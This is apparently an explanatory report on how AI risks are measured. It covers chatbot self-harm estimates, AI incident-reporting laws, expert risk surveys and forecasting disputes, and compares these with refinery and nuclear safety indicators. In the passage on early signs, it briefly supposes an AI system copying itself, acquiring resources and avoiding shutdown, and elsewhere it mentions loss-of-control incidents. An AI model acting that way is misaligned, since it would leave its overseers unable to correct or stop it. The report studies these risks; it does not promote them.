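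For comparison, the researchers searched the OECD monitor and, after removing duplicates and general commentary, found one suicide in 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025. Injuries and deaths are much rarer than bad conversations, but an analyst with only the database would have had only these four cases to study.

The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Other chatbots' users raise suicide and self-harm as often as ChatGPT's do, and the 0.15% figure, published in October 2025, holds for all of 2024 and 2025.
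- Other companies' chatbots respond as well or as badly as ChatGPT's default model, and ChatGPT's users stay on that model.
- OpenAI's test results, which come from deliberately "challenging" conversations, apply to ordinary ones.
- Each affected user has one relevant conversation a week. Some will have several, and a conversation that lasts for weeks may count more than once.
- Web traffic is a fair guide to each company's share of users, and user numbers grew in a straight line between published figures.
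- Teenagers can be grouped with adults, although most of the widely reported deaths involve teenagers.

The first two assumptions mattered more in 2025, as ChatGPT's share of the market shrank. The third could be wrong by a lot, because a company has some choice over how hard to make its own test.

Annual totals also don't show how the number of harmful conversations changed during 2025. The researchers' inputs imply about 130,000 in December 2025, compared with an average of 200,000 a month in 2024. If OpenAI's tests are a fair guide, the problem grew until the summer and then shrank quickly. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

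### How sure is "mitigating"?

Mengesha and colleagues give the label "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. To get these figures, the analyst first chooses an uncertainty factor u for each estimate, so that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. The researchers chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A computer then draws many random values within these ranges and calculates the trend in the rate each time:

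trend in rate = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

Here H is harm, E is exposure, and the subscripts mark the two years. The central estimates give 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59, and a negative number means a falling rate. The method ignores changes smaller than about 5%.

The 58.6% is lower than the probability that the rate fell, which the formulas give as about 82% on these inputs. They give the probability that it rose as about 14%. The method subtracts the second probability from the first to get roughly 68%, treats this as the weight it can classify, and divides it between the two labels in proportion to their probabilities. This deliberately penalises uncertainty about the direction of the trend.

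The result is also sensitive to the uncertainty factors, which are rough judgements. Raising the factor for harm from 2 to 3 would reduce the weight on "mitigating" to about 39%. However, the method treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the rate. The direction of the trend may therefore be more than 58.6% certain, provided that OpenAI's test results are sound.

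### Attackers do not report their attempts

The same method failed for cyberattacks on large financial firms. Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes an annual survey of data breaches, recorded 117 breaches at large financial organisations in the year to October 2024 and 50 the year after. Across financial firms of all sizes, breaches rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall among large firms probably reflects changes in who supplied Verizon with data. None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Nobody has a count of all attempted attacks, including those that failed or went unnoticed, which would be the right measure of exposure.

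Deepfake investment scams were a little easier to assess, but Mengesha and colleagues still could not classify them. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and about 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, in the first year that the FBI's report had a section on it. Many victims won't know that the person on the video call was fake, and an older estimate suggests that only about 5% of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. The researchers suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses but couldn't support this with numbers.

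Companies can estimate exposure to accidents because it roughly follows ordinary use, which they can measure, but exposure to deliberate misuse depends on what criminals plan to do. This makes it hard to set priorities, because misuse includes the weapons risks with the largest possible death tolls.

### What a count of zero says

For catastrophes the count may be zero. Suppose that nobody has carried out an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If the probability of such an attack is p each year, and the years are independent, then the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

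(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without an event | 95% upper limit on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

Four clean years are thus compatible with a yearly probability as high as 53%. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and hardly anyone believes the risk is that large. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000, one of the figures the regulator in the first section was trying to choose between, would take almost 3,000 clean years.

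Even this overstates the strength of the evidence, because the formula assumes that p stays the same. AI models in 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, so the early years are weak evidence about the present risk. If only the latest year is relevant, the limit goes back up to 95%. The count might also be too low. An attack that killed thousands would pass the detection filter, but investigators might never learn that the attacker had used a chatbot.

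The formula leaves out less serious events, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The oil refining and nuclear power industries have been studying for much longer whether small failures predict large ones.

### Who must report

Compulsory reporting can help a great deal with the filters. Since 2021 the American road safety agency has required makers and operators of self-driving cars to report certain crashes, and it recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. With crash data this good, the weight on "mitigating" was 91%, even though the mileage was an estimate.

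Laws aimed at AI in general are newer and narrower.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Duties for high-risk systems postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | In force |
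| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | A similarly small group of developers | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU law classes many hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk, so Article 73 is the provision most likely to apply to the bank with the biased model. But an EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. Mengesha and colleagues also complain that the Act's definition of a serious incident omits many harms that most people would consider serious. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI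 incidents.

None of these four provisions requires anyone to publish the reports. In the EU, reports under the two articles go to different bodies, and no one has to combine them. Officials may eventually have much better counts than the public, but researchers, journalists and funders will still depend largely on news stories.

A company may report a security breach more frankly if its rivals and attackers can't read the report. But secrecy also removes one reason for companies to behave better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in public financial filings.

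## Expert rankings and long-range forecasts

Governments and funders often turn to expert opinion when there are no past cases to count. The answers depend a good deal on the question, even within a single survey. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 people in business, government, universities and civil society rated 33 global risks, from inflation to ecosystem collapse. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th for the next two years and 5th for the next ten.

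Respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the Forum ranked the risks by score. One person's 5 could therefore mean ten thousand deaths and another's ten million. Respondents also chose a single top risk for 2026. Only 4% chose AI, but it still ranked 8th, because risks that a few people feel strongly about do better when respondents can choose only one. AI therefore ranks 5th, 8th or 30th in the same survey, and a minister could quote the rank that best supports her position.

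The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for the 30th place. Respondents may think AI's harms are still distant, or they may have counted them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The ranking can't show which explanation is right, and the two have nearly opposite implications for priorities. If the harms are distant, a government has some time, but if respondents counted them elsewhere, AI is already adding to misinformation, which came 2nd over two years, and perhaps to cyber insecurity, which came 6th.

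### A panel of 272 specialists

Saeri and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking only about AI and dividing it into 24 risks. Their 272 panellists came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. In September 2025 the panellists rated the risks and could give reasons. In October the researchers showed them charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, then let them revise their own ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop panellists from deferring to famous colleagues, and the repeated rounds should clear up disagreements that come from misreading a definition.

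For each risk, panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

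These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations | Panellists with expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
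| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% | 71 |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own conflicting goals, so a virus engineered with AI help could belong in either category. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. "False information" means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently.

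The order within the top five means very little. The average scores differ by at most 0.05 points, and all five intervals overlap. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from their panellists' answers and averaging each sample. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right.

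The 21.5% figure is also not the chance of a million deaths, because the severity scale covers money, privacy and democratic norms as well. Panellists had to use the highest level that applied in any area, according to the study's online display of results, by MIT FutureTech. A catastrophe can therefore be purely financial and build up gradually. One panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that would reach $100 billion, the financial threshold for "catastrophic".

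Readers also can't simply combine the panel's probabilities, because the result depends on how the risks are related. Suppose each of the 18 risks that the panel put at 10% or more had a chance of exactly 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the risks were independent, but 10% if they were all descriptions of the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for this combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

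### Discrimination, privacy and overreliance

Discrimination and loss of privacy are not among the top five risks by severity. With mitigations, the panel put the chance of catastrophe from each at between 5% and 10%, which is still high for harms that people usually describe as familiar. This may reflect real worry about outcomes such as a "total surveillance state", which is included in the top level for privacy. But no risk fell below 5%, and this may be partly due to the format, because people given a row of five boxes are tempted to put a few points in each.

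Some panellists were also unsure what to compare the harm with. One gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. Panellists could count all the resulting deaths, or only those beyond the number expected with whatever doctors would otherwise have used. The same uncertainty affects discrimination in hiring, where the alternative to biased software may be a biased recruiter.

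Every panellist also picked the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of panellists, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance and unsafe use, which covers people who trust AI too much, become dependent on it or use it in emergencies where it fails, came 8th on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice risks outside their own field for the wrong reasons, or that their concern includes things the severity scale leaves out. The scale seems to be part of the explanation, because none of its ten areas covers emotional dependence, lost skills or weakened friendships.

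The same thing happened more plainly with the welfare of AI systems, the 24th risk. The scale could not record harm to an AI system, and panellists said the question was confusing. The researchers left the result out of their main charts and warned against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant, but they gave no such warning about overreliance.

### Mitigations and the panel's limits

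Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. They also changed which risks ranked highest. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the chance from power centralisation fell only from 18% to 11%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. Several panellists thought these risks come from market structure and would therefore be hard to fix with safeguards on AI models.

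Saeri and colleagues advise against reading the size of each fall as a measure of how much good a safeguard would do, because risks that start higher have further to fall and some mitigations may already be under way. They also kept the description of the scenario short on purpose, so one panellist may have pictured voluntary testing and another an international treaty. They did not ask panellists which measures would work or what they would cost. A funder needs to know both, since a moderate risk that is cheap to reduce may deserve money before a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce.

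Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters also varied, from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. With 34 raters, one person changing an answer from 100% to 0% would lower the average by about three points, enough to bring the figure for environmental harm with mitigations from 12% to about 9%.

The makeup of the panel is a larger worry. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who think AI risk is exaggerated have little reason to complete three rounds of a survey about it, and specialists may be especially worried about the risks they chose to study. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

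*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of its project, says that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The full study's examples are guidelines for American dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and compare it with others that have failed, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, which "calibrated real-world frequencies" could contradict. Someone who accepts the figures should find the risk intolerable, but the comparison with dams doesn't show that the figures are accurate.

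### What an average severity score hides

Ranking risks by average severity would be a poor guide to expected harm even if every panellist were well calibrated.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Certain loss of $1 billion | 80% chance of minor harm, 20% chance of a $100 billion loss |
| Average severity | 4.0 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | About $20 billion |

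Risk A ranks far above risk B, although B's expected loss is about twenty times as large. The two calculations are

average severity = Σ pₖ × k

expected loss = Σ pₖ × Lₖ

where k is the level from 1 to 5, pₖ is its probability and Lₖ is the typical loss at that level. "Substantial" covers losses from $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" covers $100 million to $10 billion. Each step up the scale thus multiplies the loss by about 100 but adds only one point to the score.

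A real answer from the panel shows the same effect. One panellist, rating discrimination under business as usual, put 70 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic", for an average of 3.3. The panel's average for dangerous capabilities was only slightly higher, at 3.49, even though it included a 21.5% chance of catastrophe.

The averages also make dangerous capabilities and false information look almost identical. If catastrophes account for nearly all the expected loss and are equally large for both risks, the expected loss from dangerous capabilities is about 1.7 times that from false information (21.5 ÷ 12.8). The catastrophes may well differ in size, but the scale can't show this because a million deaths and human extinction both score 5.

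The average still has some merit. Panellists disagreed most sharply about how many points to give to catastrophe, so their answers about it are the least trustworthy. Each percentage point on a $100 billion loss adds $1 billion to the expected loss, as much as the whole of risk A. A ranking by expected loss would therefore mostly rank the panel's guesses about rare events. Saeri and colleagues publish the chance of catastrophe as well as the average, and a reader setting priorities should consider both. The list of the "five most severe risks", the part most people will remember, uses only the average.

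### Experts and superforecasters

Experts on a subject are not always the best people to predict it. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions, in research led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and AI experts together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months they made forecasts, argued about them and could earn money by changing other people's minds. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give these results for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

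| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median forecast was about eight times the superforecasters'. The forecast of an AI expert at the upper quartile was at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the lower quartile. The tournament's report says that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

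Organisers normally award prizes once they know who was right, but they cannot wait until 2100 to do so, and they could not award prizes after an extinction. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. In tests on other subjects, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this produced forecasts as good as ordinary scoring did. It works only if people get closer to the truth when they try harder and have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for forecasts of AI extinction, because there is little evidence for extra effort to uncover and anyone who enters a future tournament can start from the published medians.

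Saeri and colleagues chose specialists for their Delphi study because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. If specialists exaggerated every AI risk by the same factor, their ranking would still be right, and a funder with a fixed budget for AI could use it. But a finance minister could not use the inflated probabilities to compare AI with earthquakes. In practice, any exaggeration probably varies between risks, because a different group rated each one.

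The researchers also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a weak check, because 2% and 20% are an order of magnitude apart, and a government would probably treat them very differently.

### The search for early signs

If two groups disagree about the risk by 2100, it would help to find events before 2030 that they predict differently. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants were split into a "concerned" group of AI experts and a group of "sceptics", who were mainly superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030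 that would change their long-run estimates as much as possible.

A participant's estimates have to fit together as follows:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

Here "yes" and "no" are the answers to the short-run question. A question can be highly informative to one side and still do little to bring the two sides together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a concerned participant thinks the two answers are equally likely and would move from 20% to 22% after a yes, or to 18% after a no. A sceptic gives a yes only a 10% chance, and would move from 0.12% to 0.3% after a yes, or to 0.1% after a no. Both sets of numbers satisfy the formula. A no would narrow the gap between them from 19.9 percentage points to 17.9, but a yes would widen it to 21.7, because it would raise the concerned participant's forecast by 2 points and the sceptic's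 by only 0.18.

One of the best questions participants found was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics tended to find theoretical arguments about such abilities unpersuasive but said a demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group said they would worry less if AI progressed for several more years without one. Based on participants' own estimates, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

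The two groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most informative to the concerned group were largely about alignment, while those most informative to the sceptics were more often about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study's finding that many of the disagreements came from fundamental worldview differences that go beyond AI.

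The groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI could cause serious harm, though this question also covered a wider range of outcomes.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the exact figures could easily have been different. People are also not very good at predicting how they will react to news, and a real demonstration might change minds more than participants expected. As things stand, though, a regulator who plans to act once experts agree should not count on evidence from the next few years to produce that agreement.

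### How the short-run forecasts turned out

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts on short-run questions that had since been resolved. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

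Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. This weakens the argument for trusting superforecasters over AI experts on questions about AI, which rested mostly on superforecasters' record in geopolitics. It doesn't weaken the argument much, because the four test results all depend on the same general trend and so provide less evidence than four unrelated events would.

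A forecast of extinction also combines judgements about how fast AI will improve and what very capable AI would do. The Olympiad result tests only the first. A sceptic could accept that progress was faster than expected and keep an estimate close to 0.1%, believing that capable systems will remain controllable. The result should still make it harder to dismiss a risk simply because the technology seems far away.

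### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these extinction estimates. They argue that when a government restricts people, for example by banning the open release of AI models, it owes those made worse off a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number alone doesn't provide one. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, it would be sensible to ask for their evidence.

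They then go through the ways in which a forecaster could provide it.

Forecasters usually estimate the probability of an event from similar past events, which they call a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate may vary by about 20% depending on which records it uses. Political events are harder to forecast, but forecasters can still treat a country's exit from the euro, for example, as one of many failed negotiations. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether someone will build an AI system far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

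A forecaster might instead have a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid strike larger than any on record because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the number of operations in a human brain, but that figure is very uncertain and doesn't help estimate the risk of losing control of AI.

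Only judgement remains, and judgements vary by a factor of 100 or more. Tournament participants included few quantitative models in their written reasons. They speculated, for example, that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

### Can a track record help?

People often trust forecasters who have good records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the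 better forecaster got the better logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, another common measure, each would have to make about a trillion.

The reason is that the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and on those questions only slightly. If the floor is ε, the difference in their average logarithmic scores is on the order of ε². Random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, N, so

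1/√N has to be smaller than ε², which means that N has to be about 1/ε⁴

With ε = 0.01, that gives a hundred million.

These numbers depend on the forecasters answering different questions. If both answer the same ones, as they would in a tournament, most of the luck cancels out, and the same kind of calculation gives about 100,000 questions. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. About five of those 1,000 events would happen, while the cautious forecaster's answers imply ten. Researchers could therefore detect a tendency to exaggerate small risks in fields with many rare events, such as insurance. In AI, nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about rare disasters, and skill in other fields might not carry over, so the conclusion still holds for now. But the obstacle is a shortage of suitable questions, which researchers could address.

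### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates of extinction risk may be systematically too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Members of either group can signal commitment by naming a high number. All this is plausible, but the size of these effects is hard to determine.

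Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is less convincing. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure has an incentive to report a higher probability. If she thinks the true chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, she will get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. They suggest that the middle of her range might better express what she believes. But 5% is the correct figure for calculating expected harm, because if she faced many unrelated dangers with the same uncertainty about each, about one in 20 would happen.

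They leave aside the reasons estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI development. Someone who thinks a government is also responsible for the disasters it fails to prevent would reject that view. Their essay also appeared before the Olympiad result, which shows that forecasters' estimates can be too low on at least part of the question.

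They object so strongly to seemingly harmless numbers because so much is at stake. Most policymakers would regard both 0.01% and 1% as small. But a 1% chance of losing billions of lives amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths, which could justify vast spending or a halt to AI development. If one also counts everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability above zero makes preventing extinction the top priority. If a probability that nobody can check is off by a factor of 100, the case for drastic action is off by the same factor.

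### Replies to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader, commenting beneath the essay, asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The objection seems fair. Their argument shows that a high estimate can't justify a restriction by itself, but a low estimate has no better support. There are several competing rules for the separate question of how a government should choose when the probabilities are in dispute.

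Another reader pointed out that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't work out from a single probability of doom. For asteroids, the clear baseline is the risk if nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more reliable and controllable anyway to sell them. The Delphi panel's two scenarios were meant to address this problem. But "business as usual" includes whatever safety work companies were already doing in 2025, and each panellist had to judge how much that was.

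Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that merely collect researchers' numbers and report a combined figure, but they praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasons. They do not object to probabilities for unique events in principle, or to forecasts that companies or academics use for their own purposes. The Delphi study falls somewhere between those surveys and the tournament. Its researchers published the severity scale, the data and some of the panellists' comments, but the comments mostly give reasons for thinking a risk is serious and seldom explain why its probability should be 20% instead of 2%.

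Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of events that happen often enough to test the forecasters, such as results on AI benchmarks or changes in the labour market. Even then, a poor definition can make a forecast uninformative. When they wrote, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate, but thought that an AI system could pass all three exams without showing whether it could replace a single worker.

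## How oil refineries and nuclear plants measure rare disasters

Oil refineries and nuclear power plants have long tried to use small, frequent failures to estimate the risk of rare disasters, much as astronomers use small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones. BP tracked the wrong small failures at its Texas City refinery. American nuclear regulators have done better, but under conditions that mostly don't hold for AI.

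### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped in flammable liquid without letting any out. At one point the liquid was 158 feet deep while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

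BP's managers had thought safety was improving. In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. Executives considered intervening at the site but held back because the rate had improved. The company raised the site's bonuses, although three workers had died there in 2004.

Meanwhile, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the actions recommended by its own investigations of process safety incidents. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

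Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which covers fires, explosions and chemical releases. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reviewed BP's refineries and said that BP had significantly reduced injuries but had mistaken this for evidence of good process safety (CBS News, *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*).

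The mistake is easy to make because falls and similar accidents make up most of the total. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 96 from falls, vehicles and tools and 4 from fires and releases. If managers halve the first group while the second doubles, the total drops to 56. The injury rate improves by 44% even though an explosion has become more likely.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, relied on the same measure and concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Because OSHA set its priorities by injuries, which it could count, it paid less attention to the sites where a disaster was most likely.

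### Do small and large accidents share causes?

Many safety managers believed in the accident pyramid, which goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In 1931 he claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Even if the ratio is right, preventing minor accidents will prevent major ones only if they have the same causes.

At Texas City, the causes of the disaster were largely different from the causes of everyday injuries. A seat belt rule, for example, doesn't fix a faulty level gauge. The CSB also cites the process safety expert Trevor Kletz, who found that many companies with major accidents had very low rates of injuries that caused lost working time. His cases show that a low injury rate doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid a major accident. They can't show whether companies with low rates have fewer major accidents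 on average, because he described only companies that had already had one.

A pyramid made only of process failures is more plausible. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The vent system had also been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents and left three out of its databases. The same kinds of failure led to the explosion. However, one refinery's record isn't enough to estimate how often such failures lead to disaster, because other refineries may have had just as many without exploding.

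After Texas City, the industry developed separate indicators for process safety. The American Petroleum Institute published them in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, which sorts them into four tiers, and issued a third edition in 2021. The examples below apply the tiers to Texas City in hindsight.

| Tier | What it covers | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | The release that caused the explosion |
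| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Some of the 607 losses of containment in 2004 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Liquid above the range of the tower's gauge |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Overdue safety actions |

*Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains that a major event may be imminent if minor ones become more frequent. Tiers 3 and 4 are therefore leading indicators, while Tiers 1 and 2 count releases that have already happened.

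The public mainly sees figures on releases. According to API's *Recommended Practice 754*, Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for nationwide public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at individual plants. Companies write their own definitions for Tiers 3 and 4 because a useful measure of discipline at one plant may be meaningless at another. An outsider who obtained the figures therefore couldn't easily compare two refineries. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors most needs the early warnings in Tiers 3 and 4, but they are the hardest to compare. The three labour unions on the drafting committee withdrew in August 2009, according to slides by Keim, who presented the practice for the institute.

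### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

Refinery indicators show whether failures are becoming more common, but not how close any one of them came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to calculate this. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, although an expert committee had recommended such analysis the year before. A precursor is an event that went part of the way to core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and starts to break down.

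Federal rules require nuclear plants to report specified failures, including many that hurt nobody. Reviewers discard most of the reports and send the rest to analysts, who use a computer model of the plant involved. The model lists the ways each failure could have led to core damage and includes the probability that each remaining pump, valve, generator or human action would fail.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two versions of the calculation. If something has actually disturbed the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance. For a simple sequence with two remaining safeguards, this is

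P(core damage) = P(first safeguard fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

and the model adds up many such sequences. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

increase in probability ≈ (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × years the fault lasted

Suppose a broken emergency generator raises the rate of core damage from 2 to 6 in 100,000 per year (these rates are invented). If the generator stays broken for 94 days, the added probability of core damage is about 1 in 100,000. If workers repair it in one day, the added probability is about 1 in 9 million.

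An event normally counts as a precursor if the estimated chance that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls an event "important" at 1 in 10,000 or above and "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or above, and it reports significant events to Congress. Some plants have a higher threshold for disturbances. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut part of its outside power. The estimate was 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

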